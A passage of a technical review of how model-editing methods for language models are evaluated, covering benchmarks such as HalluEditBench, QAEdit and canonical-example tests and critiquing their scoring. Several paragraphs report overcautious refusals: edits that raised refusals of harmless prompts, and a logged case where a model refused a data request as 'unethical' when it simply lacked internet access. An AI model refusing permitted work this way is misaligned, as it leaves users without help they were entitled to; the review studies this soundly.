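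The biographies require much longer answers than ZsRE, and this difference in length may explain the changes in the methods' ranking better than the source of the errors does. On LLaMA-3, GRACE's perplexity rose from 1.05 after one edit to 71.0 after ten, so most of the difficulty seems to come from storing several sentences together. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that GRACE's single stored value may be too small to encode a long text, but that cannot be the whole explanation, given the low perplexity after one edit.

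Neither the WISE nor the MEMOIR paper measures generalization on the biographies. The set contains no paraphrases, and both papers say that no suitable measure exists. Researchers could instead ask the edited model a question about the new sentence, such as which club Bill Brown first played for. A model can have a perplexity close to 1 on the exact sentence and still get that question wrong.

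## Edits taught by one sentence and tested in longer text

In *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) focused on whether a model could use a corrected sentence in other text, which the biography test did not check. They taught each behaviour with one simple example, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", and tested the model only on more complex text, such as a paragraph about Mauritius that leads up to the name of its capital. Some examples teach something other than a fact, such as avoiding a stereotype, balancing "he" and "she", or conjugating a rare verb.

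### The success threshold and the loss bound

Each canonical example has a prefix x, one or two continuations, and a loss function L that expresses what the editor wants. For a capital city y, the loss is L = −log p(y | x). A test item succeeds if its loss is below a threshold δ:

s = 1 if L < δ, and 0 otherwise.

For capitals, δ = −log 0.2, or about 1.61, so the model must give the right city a probability of at least 20%. Suppose the unedited model gives Port Louis 12% at the end of a test paragraph. Its loss is 2.12, so it fails. If an edit raises the probability to 25%, the loss falls to 1.39 and the model succeeds. The threshold is low because a capital's name is rarely the only word that could come next.

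A second rule limits side effects. On a sample G of general web text, the edited parameters θ′ must satisfy

E_G[−log p(x; θ′)] / E_G[−log p(x; θ)] ≤ 1 + ε,

where ε is 0.001, 0.0001 or 0.00001. If the original model has an average loss of 3, the strictest bound allows the edited one at most 3.00003. The bound covers a whole batch of edits, since one model learns all the examples in a dataset together.

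An average loss, like drawdown, can hide damage to some texts behind gains on others. Hewitt and colleagues therefore added texts where an edit might spread too far. One describes Japan's old temples and leads up to the word "Kyoto". A model that had learned "Tokyo" too broadly would get that word wrong.

### Who wrote the test texts

| Dataset | Examples taught | Test texts | What counts as success | Source of the test texts |
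|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 119 | 583 | At least 20% on the capital | GPT-4 |
| Chief executives | 86 | 403 | At least 5% on the name | GPT-4 |
| Recent people and things | 76 | 486 | At least 5% on a name | Wikipedia |
| Stereotypes (StereoSet) | 1,053 | 1,053 | Under 0.1% on the stereotyped word | Crowdworkers |
| Pronouns for occupations | 20 | 360 | "He" and "she" within a factor of 1.5 | Templates, some reworded by a language model |
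| Rare verbs | 240 | 360 | Correct form 16 times as probable | Templates, with some endings by a language model |

Only the Wikipedia passages are natural inputs. People wrote the StereoSet sentences specifically to express stereotypes. GPT-4's paragraphs imitate natural text, but its instructions were to make clear that the capital was about to come up, which makes the task easier. Someone writing about trade in Mauritius might mention Port Louis without leading up to it.

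The Wikipedia test has a different weakness. A language model wrote the paragraph that teaches each subject, but the edited model is tested on names from the subject's Wikipedia entry. For the singer Phoebe Bridgers, one such name is Pasadena, her birthplace. If the teaching paragraph does not mention Pasadena, a wrong answer shows nothing about the editing method.

The language model GPT-J already succeeded on 42.8% of the capital paragraphs before any edit, because Hewitt and colleagues did not limit the tests to cases the model was known to get wrong. They therefore report each method's gain in success rate over the unedited model.

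### Results by method and loss bound

Hewitt and colleagues first compared three methods on seven Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with ε = 0.0001. LoRA did best on average, followed by MEMIT and then full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter. None of the three helped meaningfully on StereoSet or the Wikipedia passages, the two datasets with human-written test texts. Edits may transfer poorly to human writing, but these two datasets also differ from the others in what they teach.

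MEMIT's loss to LoRA depends heavily on whether the words that name the subject, such as "Romania", are marked. MEMIT normally requires this marking, but in the main comparison it received only the sentence, so it treated the whole prefix "The capital of Romania is" as the subject. When Hewitt and colleagues marked the subject, MEMIT's gain on the largest Pythia model rose from 2.7 to 21.0 percentage points for capitals, from 1.7 to 21.8 for chief executives, and from 7.3 to 32.2 for pronouns. It still failed on stereotypes and verbs.

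Their own method, sense fine-tuning, needs a special kind of language model called a Backpack. A Backpack stores several "sense vectors" for each word in its vocabulary and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the vectors for the words so far:

h = Σⱼ Σₗ αⱼₗ c(xⱼ)ₗ,

where c(xⱼ)ₗ is the l-th sense vector of word j and αⱼₗ is its weight in this context. Sense fine-tuning finds the vectors that carry more weight in the canonical example than in general text. It then trains about ten of them per example and freezes nearly everything else. To teach that Nauru's capital is Yaren, it changes vectors belonging to "aur", a fragment of "Nauru", so that they raise the score of "Yaren" whenever the model gives them weight.

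GPT-J has no sense vectors, so Hewitt and colleagues edited a Backpack model 1/35 the size of GPT-J and added the resulting change in log-probabilities to GPT-J's predictions. The table shows the average gain over the six datasets, in percentage points.

| Model | ε | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Sense fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack (29.6% before editing) | 0.001 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
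| | 0.00001 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-J (40.2% before editing) | 0.001 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| | 0.0001 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

On GPT-J, a different method wins at each bound on allowed damage, so a ranking means little without its bound. The ranking also depends on the model, since LoRA beat full fine-tuning on Pythia but trailed it on the Backpack.

The gain of 4.8 points against 0.3 comes mostly from template sentences. At the strictest bound, sense fine-tuning gained 12.0 points on pronouns and 10.6 on verbs, together nearly four-fifths of its average gain. It gained 1.9 points on StereoSet and only 0.2 on the Wikipedia passages. Pronouns suit the method because it can attach a higher score for "she" directly to the word "sheriff". At the loosest bound, it made the Backpack worse at predicting definitions of the groups in StereoSet, but not at the strictest.

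### When the model writes the long text

Hewitt and colleagues used long prompts but scored only a few words of output. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) tests edited models on whole passages. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the model writes one article about the tower and another about the Champ de Mars, the park beside it. Each prompt lists properties to include, such as the city and the architect. Rosati and colleagues built 7,389 such pairs of prompts from CounterFact and ZsRE.

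Eight graduate students rated articles for 12 edits. The articles came from Llama-2-7b-chat edited with ROME, from the unedited model, and from people who wrote as if the edit were true. The students scored them from 1 to 7 on nine questions about whether the articles reflected the edit, left other facts unchanged, contradicted themselves or each other, stayed on topic and read naturally. Human writing scored highest, and the unedited model beat ROME on almost everything except reflecting the edit and staying on topic.

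For a larger comparison, Rosati and colleagues trained a model to imitate ratings by GPT-4 and the students, then applied it to 300 edits per method. Its scores had little relation to the usual short-answer measures. The score for how well the article reflected the edit had a rank correlation of 0.10 with edit success, 0.13 with generalization and 0.17 with locality. Scores for keeping other facts and avoiding contradictions had almost no correlation with any short-answer measure (−0.08 to 0.05).

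Unreliable ratings explain some of this. The students' agreement was only 0.34 overall (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and −0.02 on whether an article contradicted itself. But they agreed better on whether an article reflected the edit (0.55), so unreliable ratings are a less convincing explanation for the correlation of 0.10.

On Llama-2-7b-chat, ROME and MEMIT scored highest for reflecting the edit in the main article, at 5.4 each. They scored only 1.9 and 2.0 for keeping other facts, against 3.5 for the unedited model. The scoring exaggerates this damage, because the raters' instructions count "The Eiffel Tower is located in France" as an old fact that the article should keep, so a model that correctly places the tower in Italy loses points. Still, the human writers kept more old facts than ROME did under the same rule. One edit that moved the band Barren Earth to Sydney also changed the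 band's members and style of music in the article.

Other articles contradicted themselves. One said that Nintendo created the iPod and, in the next sentence, that Apple did. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) guards against such reversals by requiring the generated text, which is up to 50 tokens long, to include the new answer and exclude the old one.

Rosati and colleagues also compared false and true targets on ZsRE. These are the ratings for how well Llama-2-7b-chat's main article reflected the edit:

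| Editor | False target | True target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| IKE | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| ROME | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| MEMIT | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| MEND | 3.0 | 5.0 |

With true targets, fine-tuning and MEND gain two points and ROME gains almost nothing, so fine-tuning overtakes ROME. Much of this may come from existing knowledge, since Llama-2 already gave the true target in 58% of cases. The unedited scores should show how much, but they are the same for both kinds of target, so Rosati and colleagues probably rated the unedited articles against only one kind.

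Later tests often compare long answers with a reference text instead. *μKE* (2025) reports ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the answer in the same order. On one set of long answers, the unedited Llama-3 scored 23.7, MEMIT 30.5, and UnKE, an editor designed for long texts, 93.3. On a long-text version of CounterFact, UnKE's score fell from 96.4 to 32.9 when the question was paraphrased. Such overlap scores also don't measure whether the rest of an answer contradicts the reference.

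### Bias and refusal on real users' prompts

Few studies test behaviour edits on prompts from real users. The closest is a hiring study by Karvonen and Marks (2025), *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took real information technology résumés, changed the names to suggest a candidate's race or gender, and asked language models whether to interview each person. Like Hewitt and colleagues, they derived the edit from simple cases and tested it on richer ones.

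The edit changes activations while the model runs. Karvonen and Marks first used 116 scenario templates written by a language model to find a direction u in the activations that separates, for example, Black from White candidates. The edit replaces each activation v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is v's position along u and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If those averages are 2 and 4, every activation moves to 3 along that direction, so the model can no longer use it to tell the groups apart.

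Given only a résumé and an instruction not to discriminate, four open models showed racial gaps in interview rates of under 2 percentage points, which would have made this edit look unnecessary. When Karvonen and Marks added text from Meta's public careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. The edit typically reduced gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the résumé suggested race only through a college alumni group. It lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

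The résumés and company descriptions are natural, but the names and hiring instructions are artificial, and most prompts had no detailed job description. The result therefore supports testing in realistic contexts, but it does not show how the edit would perform in an employer's own system.

Research on needless refusal relies mainly on benchmark prompts. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma et al., 2026) added template expressions of distress to the start of 512 requests from existing benchmarks. This raised Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on harmless requests from 5.7% to 22.9%. Shifting the model's activations in the opposite direction, at one fixed strength, lowered the rate to 18.8%. People in distress may write quite differently from these prompts.

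*Steer2Edit* (2026) tested a safety edit to Llama-2-7b-chat on about 1,000 harmless prompts selected because safety-trained models often refuse them. The edit raised the average safety score from 49.9% to 88.1% and refusals of these prompts from 60.1% to 66.4%. Such prompts can reveal a side effect but not how often ordinary users would encounter it.

The scoring can mislead here as well. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) edited models to stop them from answering harmful questions that GPT-4 had written. Unsafe answers almost disappeared, but several models produced little except one repeated word, which an automatic classifier counted as safe.

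Real conversations could provide a natural test. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined logs from WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found refusals in 138 of 450 labelled conversations. The selection over-represents refusals, so this rate is not typical. In one case, the model refused to collect data from a website, calling it "unethical", when the real obstacle was that it had no internet access. People would still have to judge which refusals were needless.

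## Factual errors confirmed before the edit: HalluEditBench

Standard test sets for factual editing include many questions that models already answer correctly before any edit, as Hewitt and colleagues' capital-city tests did for GPT-J. Huang and colleagues found that the unedited Llama2-7B scored 37% on ZsRE, 47% on WikiData-recent (a set of recent facts from Wikidata) and 61% on WikiBio, the biographies that Hartvigsen and colleagues adapted from GPT-3's errors. A high score after editing is therefore poor evidence of how many errors an editor repaired. To measure repair directly, Huang and colleagues built HalluEditBench, in which each model is edited only on questions that it first answered wrongly. The name comes from "hallucination", a false statement that a language model makes up.

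### What a head start does to the final score

Let p be the share of questions that a model answers correctly before editing, and r the share of its errors that the editor repairs. If editing spoils none of the answers that were already right, the final score is

S = p + (1 − p)r.

Llama2-7B would answer about 375 of 1,000 ZsRE questions correctly before any editing, so an editor that did nothing would score 37%. An editor that brought the total to about 688 correct answers would score 69%, even though it repaired only half of the 625 errors.

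Solving for r gives (S − p)/(1 − p), the lowest repair rate that could have produced the score. If the editor also made some right answers wrong, it must have repaired more of the wrong ones. The table shows the scores Huang and colleagues report for Llama2-7B, with the minimum repair rate in brackets. FT-L fine-tunes a single layer and limits how much its weights can change.

| Editor | WikiData-recent | ZsRE | WikiBio |
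|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 37.5% | 61.4% |
| FT-L | 56.3% (17%) | 53.8% (26%) | 66.7% (14%) |
| MEMIT | 97.1% (94%) | 95.9% (93%) | 94.7% (86%) |
| ROME | 97.4% (95%) | 96.9% (95%) | 95.9% (89%) |
| FT-M | 100% (100%) | 99.98% (99.97%) | 100% (100%) |
| LoRA | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |

The head start matters a lot for a weak editor. FT-L could have scored 66.7% on the biographies by repairing as few as one error in seven. The head start makes almost no difference for the strongest editors, because a score near 100% requires repairing nearly all the errors.

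The scores before editing may also overstate how often Llama2-7B answered correctly. If accuracy on ZsRE counts matching tokens, as it presumably does on the biographies, the model gave fully correct answers to fewer than 37% of the ZsRE questions.

### From Wikidata facts to confirmed errors

Huang and colleagues started with 143,557 facts from Wikidata, covering 26 topics in nine domains such as art, health and geography. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Trinidad and Tobago, highest point, El Cerro del Aripo). They dropped every fact whose subject and relation had more than one object in the data. Canada, for example, has diplomatic relations with both India and Greece, so a model that answers India is correct even if the record lists Greece.

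Huang and colleagues then used rules to turn the remaining facts into questions, with each fact's object as the right answer. They asked three chat models the questions and kept the ones each model got wrong, which came to 12,619 for Llama2-7B, 13,210 for Llama3-8B and 14,366 for Mistral-v0.3-7B. They sampled about 2,000 of these per model for the benchmark. Llama3-8B, for instance, gave "Pierrepont Hill" as the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago and "Vincenzo" as the founder of Fiat.

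The facts and the errors are real, but the questions are constructed, as the stiff wording of "Who was Fiat founded by?" suggests. The check for ambiguity also works only where Wikidata is complete. The record lists Giovanni Agnelli as Fiat's founder, but he founded it with several partners, and an answer giving one of their names would count as wrong.

All answers are decoded at temperature 0, so the model always picks the most probable next token and gives the same answer to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues score the answers by accuracy, but they do not specify the instructions given with the questions or the rule for matching an answer to the record. The matching rule affects which questions enter the test as well as the final scores. A strict rule that rejected "Agnelli" for "Giovanni Agnelli" would admit a question that the model had answered correctly, and an edit that only taught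 it to add the first name would count as a repair.

### Five measures on one fact

For every fact, GPT-4o wrote further questions, which Huang and colleagues checked by hand. These are the ones for Trinidad and Tobago:

| Measure | What the edited model has to answer | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | The original question | El Cerro del Aripo |
| Generalization | The question in other words | El Cerro del Aripo |
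| | Is it El Cerro del Aripo? | Yes |
| | Is it Pierrepont Hill? | No |
| | A choice of four mountains | El Cerro del Aripo |
| | Which country has El Cerro del Aripo as its highest point? | Trinidad and Tobago |
| Portability | Which mountain range contains the country's highest point? | Northern Range |
| Locality | What is the country's capital? | Same as before the edit |
| Robustness | Is it El Cerro del Aripo, after the user calls the earlier answer wrong? | Yes |

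Edit success is 0% before editing by design, because it is measured on questions the model answered wrong. The other measures can start above 0%. Unedited models got some of the generalization questions right, so an error confirmed with one wording may not appear with another. Random guessing also gets half the yes-or-no questions right on average. Generalization scores therefore need to be compared with the unedited model's scores, as did scores on the generated pictures for vision-language models.

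Portability measures whether the model can reason from the new fact, using questions that need two to six steps. Unedited models also answered some of these correctly, and Huang and colleagues suggest that they had memorised the answers. Their examples also show a simpler explanation, which is that a wrong belief can lead to the right answer. The four-step question about Trinidad and Tobago asks for the capital of the island whose mountain range contains the country's highest point. The answer is Port of Spain, and a model that believes the highest point is Pierrepont Hill would still have good reason to give it. Someone called Vincenzo would probably be Italian too, so the questions about the nationality of Fiat's founder and his country's capital have the same answers before and after the edit. A right answer to such a question is weak evidence that the model used the new fact, though a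 fall in the score still shows damage.

To test robustness, the user repeats the challenge for up to ten turns, and the score is the share of "yes" answers in each turn. A model that said "yes" to every question would get a perfect score, but asking about Pierrepont Hill in the same way would reveal that it agrees to everything.

### Results for seven methods

Besides the five editors in the earlier table, Huang and colleagues tested GRACE and ICE, a simpler relative of IKE that puts the new fact in the prompt without worked examples. FT-M's edit success was only about 60% on Llama2-7B and Mistral, and MEMIT also scored well below its results on the older datasets. From worst to best, the editors generally ranked FT-L, FT-M, MEMIT, ROME, LoRA, ICE, GRACE across the three models. GRACE led partly because the test repeats the edited question word for word, which suits a method that looks up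 saved activations.

Of the five methods that Huang and colleagues also ran on the older sets, only FT-M changed rank, falling from level or nearly level with LoRA to below MEMIT and ROME. They take the lower scores as a sign that existing assessments are unreliable, and they attribute the problem to test sets that do not check for errors beforehand. That cannot explain FT-M's fall, because to reach 99.98% on ZsRE it had to correct practically every error that Llama2-7B made there. Something else about HalluEditBench must be harder for FT-M, either the questions or the way the model has to produce its answers. Testing the same edits on the same questions, with answers produced first as in the older sets and then as in HalluEditBench, would separate these explanations.

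High edit success did not carry over to other questions about the same fact. Every method except ICE improved generalization only slightly or lowered it. GRACE scored below the unedited model on all five kinds of generalization question, which is odd because it is designed to leave other inputs alone. At temperature 0, any question it left alone would get the same answer as before, so its replacement values must have affected many questions other than the edited one without leading to the right answers. On portability, every method except ICE mostly scored below the unedited model, and ICE gained little.

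Locality was low for most methods and varied greatly with the model. On Llama3-8B and Mistral, five of the seven methods changed the answer to more than 60% of the locality questions. The exceptions were FT-M, which kept about 80% of Mistral's answers, and ICE, which kept about 60% of Llama3-8B's. LoRA had the second-best locality on Llama2-7B and the second-worst on Mistral. FT-L kept about 60% of Llama2-7B's answers in the business domain and almost none of Mistral's. The locality questions concern the subject of the edit, so they are harder than randomly drawn ones. If a change in wording alone counted as a new answer, the scores overstate the damage.

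Robustness also depended on the model. On Llama2-7B, agreement with the corrected fact dropped sharply for every method as the user kept objecting. On the other two models, agreement stayed steady for ROME and MEMIT but dropped easily for ICE and GRACE, the two methods with the highest edit success. Changing the weights does not seem to be enough to make a correction robust, because LoRA changes what the network computes in much the same way as ROME and MEMIT and was not robust either.

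### Rare medical facts with several right answers

Language models make many errors about subjects that seldom appear in their training data, and medicine has many such subjects. In *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) tested whether editing methods have more trouble with rare facts than with common ones. They took facts from SNOMED CT, a large database of clinical terms, and counted how many of 37 million abstracts from the medical index PubMed mentioned both the subject and the object of each fact. They classed a fact as rare if fewer than ten abstracts mentioned both. Of the 28,375 test facts, 22,952 were rare, and only 210 had a subject and object that appeared together in at least a thousand abstracts.

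Hand-written templates gave three wordings of each fact. For the body part where a condition occurs, the edit used a sentence beginning "The finding site of", a direct question tested the model's knowledge, and "Where is X typically found?" tested generalization. Some templates change the meaning. For example, a condition's "causative agent" can be a chemical, but the reworded question is about which pathogen causes it.

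| Editor | Edit success, rare | Edit success, common | Reworded, rare | Reworded, common | Locality, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 98.7% | 68.4% | 72.5% | 83.7% |
| MEND | 91.3% | 91.0% | 46.8% | 49.9% | 89.6% |
| MEMIT | 86.2% | 89.9% | 47.4% | 50.0% | 98.1% |
| IKE | 83.9% | 85.9% | 43.7% | 48.8% | 97.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 32.5% | 34.8% | 40.4% | 44.6% | 96.8% |

Yi and colleagues conclude that edited models memorize the wording of a rare fact but generalize it less well than a common one. The gap on reworded questions is 3 to 5 percentage points. With 210 common facts, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could account for much of the gap in any one row. The gap is in the same direction for all five editors, but they were tested on the same facts, so their results are not independent.

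This test was not limited to facts the model got wrong before the edit, so the model may already have been able to answer some of the questions correctly. That would plausibly explain why fine-tuning scored higher on the reworded questions than on the sentences used for training.

Ambiguity is a larger problem. Among the rare facts, 90.4% have a subject and relation with several right answers, the kind that Huang and colleagues removed. For example, one record links hypertension to heart disease, but stroke and kidney disease would also be right. If the scorer accepts only the object in the record, it marks "stroke" as an error, and an edit can then change an answer that was already right.

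Much of the apparent difficulty of rare facts may come from scoring against a single recorded answer when several are right. The unedited models' accuracy hardly depended on how rare a fact was when only one answer was right, but it rose with the number of shared abstracts when several were. A model asked about hypertension will tend to name the condition most often mentioned with it in the training data, and the scorer marks that answer correct only if it matches the record.

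The biomedical model BioMedLM was 42% more accurate, in relative terms, on rare facts with one right answer than on rare facts with several. ROME edits reduced this difference to 16%. Removing every ambiguous fact, as HalluEditBench does, would make the scores easier to interpret but leave only about a tenth of the rare facts.

### Invented software packages

A test can also confirm errors without requiring a single right answer. Programmers often ask language models which Python packages to use, and the models sometimes name packages that do not exist. An attacker can register malicious software under such a name and wait for people to install it. In one example, when asked for packages that work with a weather centre's tools, Llama-3.1-8B named two real packages, cffi and iris, and two invented ones, ecmwfr and pyeawr.

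*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected prompts on which a model repeatedly invents packages. A language model wrote the prompts from descriptions of popular packages, so they are constructed inputs. Liu and colleagues ran each prompt five times at temperature 0.7 and looked up every package in PyPI, the public index of Python packages. They counted a package as real only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff. They kept a prompt if more than half of the five answers contained an invented package, which left 741 prompts for DeepSeekCoder, 609 for Qwen3 and 1,134 for Llama-3.1. This is a stronger check than HalluEditBench's single answer because it excludes prompts on which a model invents packages only occasionally.

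Their editor, BOUND, first looks for the weight matrices that most affect whether the model starts its answer with an invented name or a real one. It adds LoRA matrices to the top five and trains them to minimise

L = L_valid + 0.15 · L_invented + 0.03 · L_loc.

L_valid falls as the model becomes more likely to list the real packages from its earlier answers. L_loc is the divergence between the original and edited models' next-token predictions on related prompts. The middle term is

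L_invented = −(1/|H|) Σ log(1 − p(h)),

where H is the set of invented names for the prompt and p(h) is the probability, adjusted for length, that the model continues with the name h. Lowering p(h) from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces that name's contribution from 0.69 to 0.11.

Liu and colleagues edited each model on 50 prompts at a time, repeated this with four different sets of 50, and averaged the results. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1 on the 934 held-out prompts. DINM is an editing method designed to stop harmful answers.

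| Editor | Answers naming an invented package | Invented share of packages named | Answers naming a real package |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 43% | 82% |
| BOUND | 40% | 20% | 84% |
| Full fine-tuning | 56% | 35% | 83% |
| MEMIT | 74% | 39% | 83% |
| ROME | 16% | 43% | 1% |
| DINM | 4% | 6% | 26% |

DINM and ROME have the best scores in the first column, but the last column shows that they mostly stopped the model from recommending real packages. ROME was at a disadvantage because it edits what a model recalls about a named subject, and a request for useful packages has no such subject. MEMIT has the same limitation and left the model nearly unchanged.

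Across the three models, BOUND lowered the share of packages that were invented from 44% to 15% on new prompts. Fine-tuning every weight tended to overfit to the 50 edited prompts. On DeepSeekCoder, it reduced the share of answers containing an invented package to 6% on the edited prompts, but the share was 48% on new prompts. With BOUND, the corresponding figures were 20% and 37%.

BOUND's benefit was smaller on other tasks. It cut the share of invented packages by 34% relative to the unedited models when the edited models wrote installation commands, and by 13% when they wrote whole programs. Fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1 named no packages, real or invented, in its installation commands.

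Removing the term that rewards real packages reduced the share of answers with a real package from 82% to 15%, averaged over the three models. However, the scoring does not check whether the package is useful. A model that recommended the popular package NumPy for every task would have a perfect score in all three columns. Each prompt is derived from the description of an existing package, so a further check could count how often the edited model still recommends that package.

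## Real questions and stricter scoring: QAEdit

FT-M may have done worse on HalluEditBench than on ZsRE because the questions were harder or because the models had to answer differently. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues separated these two factors. They edited models on ZsRE, CounterFact and QAEdit, a new set drawn from existing question-answering tests. They scored every edit twice, once by the rules common in editing papers and once by rules closer to ordinary use.

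### Where the questions come from

QAEdit combines three sources. Natural Questions supplies 3,610 queries that people typed into Google, TriviaQA 11,313 questions written by trivia enthusiasts, and SimpleQA 4,326 short questions that OpenAI collected to test language models. Only the Google queries, 19% of the total, clearly came from people who wanted an answer. The SimpleQA questions are constructed inputs in the strict sense because people wrote them to test models, although the answers are meant to be true.

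QAEdit's questions vary much more in wording than ZsRE's templates. Two examples are "Which is the ring finger for male in India?" and "What kind of beer is St. Pauli Girl?" GPT-4 identified the subject of each question, which some editing methods need, and wrote a paraphrase to test generalization. The locality questions are a random sample from ZsRE.

Some real questions also have bad labels. One asks for the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament. Its label is the boxer Mary Kom, who joined in 2016, but the dancer Rukmini Devi Arundale became a nominated member in 1952. Another asks "When does April Fools' Day end at noon?", which has no sensible answer. Testing each model only on questions it fails makes this problem worse, because when the label is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure and the question stays in. The filter kept 53% to 66%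 of the questions, depending on the model.

### Two ways to score one edit

The two scoring procedures differ in four parts. Yang and colleagues call the second one WILD.

| Part | Usual scoring | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The bare question, worded as in the edit | The question after an instruction to answer it |
| Decoding | Teacher forcing | The model continues from its own words |
| Stopping point | The length of the target answer | A full stop, a line break or the model's own end marker |
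| Judge | Share of tokens that match the target | GPT-4o-mini marks the answer right or wrong |

Teacher forcing means that the scorer feeds the model the correct earlier tokens while it predicts each token of the answer. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) contrasts it with ordinary generation. Under teacher forcing, the model's j-th token is

ŷⱼ = argmax p(v | x, y\*₁, …, y\*ⱼ₋₁),

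where x is the prompt, v runs over the vocabulary and the y\* are tokens of the target. In ordinary generation, the model's own earlier tokens take their place:

ŷⱼ = argmax p(v | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷⱼ₋₁).

Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The target is "BC Jean and Toby Gad", and for simplicity each word counts as one token. The edited model's first word is "Beyoncé". The scorer replaces it with "BC", and the model continues correctly with "Jean". The model then predicts "is" instead of "and", and after the scorer corrects this too, it gets "Toby" and "Gad" right. Three of the five words match, so the edit scores 60%. Without these corrections, the model writes "Beyoncé is the writer" and scores zero.

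### Questions and scoring pulled apart

Yang and colleagues tested six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. They left out MEND on Llama-3 because the two are incompatible. The table shows average edit success.

| Scoring | ZsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 95.6% | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| WILD | 43.8% | 55.7% | 38.9% |
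| Difference (points) | 51.8 | 40.8 | 56.7 |

Stricter scoring lowers results by 41 to 57 points, depending on the dataset. Under WILD, scores on QAEdit are 5 points lower than on ZsRE and 17 points lower than on CounterFact. Under the usual scoring, they are less than one point lower, so testing these editors on real questions without changing the scoring would have shown almost no drop.

The paper's abstract contrasts 38.5% success with the 96.8% "previously reported". Both numbers match averages for Llama-2-7b-chat on QAEdit, with the same editing methods and questions scored under the two procedures. None of the difference therefore comes from using real questions.

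Even the 5-point gap between ZsRE and QAEdit may not come from the questions themselves. Yang and colleagues removed the questions that a model could already answer from QAEdit but not from ZsRE. If the editors corrected 38.9% of errors on both sets, and the models could already answer 8% of the ZsRE questions, the ZsRE score would be 43.8%. Huang and colleagues measured a much higher score for unedited Llama2-7B, but they probably counted matching tokens, which can raise the score a lot. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) found that unedited GPT-J predicted 27.8% of the target tokens on ZsRE's test questions, but only 6.6% of its written answers contained the target. The newer models that Yang and colleagues used could plausibly have scored 8% before editing, even under strict scoring.

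A head start is a less plausible explanation if ZsRE's targets are false. Yang and colleagues describe its entries as counterfactual, but other papers treat the answers as true. The 17-point gap to CounterFact is harder to explain this way, because that would require a head start of 27% on targets that are false by design.

### Which method comes first

The averages also hide opposite changes in individual methods. The table ranks three of them by edit success under WILD.

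| Model | ZsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | ROME 74.1%, MEMIT 68.5%, FT-M 56.2% | FT-M 86.7%, ROME 83.6%, MEMIT 79.7% | FT-M 61.1%, ROME 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2% |
| Mistral-7b | MEMIT 70.7%, ROME 60.8%, FT-M 44.1% | MEMIT 88.7%, ROME 86.6%, FT-M 73.3% | MEMIT 56.3%, FT-M 56.2%, ROME 55.5% |
| Llama-3-8b | ROME 82.0%, MEMIT 80.3%, FT-M 70.6% | FT-M 91.6%, MEMIT 88.2%, ROME 87.7% | ROME 69.1%, MEMIT 64.9%, FT-M 56.0% |

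On Llama-2, QAEdit gives the same order as CounterFact, and on Llama-3 it gives the same order as ZsRE. The two older datasets give different orders on both models. So the order depends on the dataset, but the differences don't match the split between natural and constructed questions.

ROME's average score drops 11 points from ZsRE to QAEdit and MEMIT's drops 14, while FT-M's rises by one. A head start on ZsRE would have helped all three methods, so it cannot explain why only two of them fell. The contrast is clearer on reworded questions, where FT-M scores lowest of the three on ZsRE and highest on QAEdit with every model.

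One possible reason is that ROME and MEMIT need the subject of the question to be identified. ZsRE's templates have a slot for the subject, but for QAEdit, GPT-4 had to find it in sentences such as "When is the world consumer right day celebrated?" Hewitt and colleagues had already found that MEMIT did far better when the subject was marked. FT-M trains on the answer and doesn't need the subject.

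FT-M's successful edits also damaged Llama-3 considerably. Under WILD, the model kept only 61% of its answers to unrelated questions after a single edit from QAEdit and 14% after one from CounterFact. After ROME edits, it kept 92% and 85%, respectively. Ranked by edit success alone, FT-M would come first on CounterFact with this model.

### Changing one part at a time

Yang and colleagues then varied the four parts separately on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8b. In the table, "cut" means the answer ends at the target's length, and "free" means it continues until the model or a stop token ends it.

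| Prompt | Decoding, stopping point, judge | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Teacher forcing, cut, token match | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| | Own words, cut, token match | 100% | 96.7% | 92.9% | 76.5% | 99.6% |
| | Own words, cut, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 95.4% | 88.6% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
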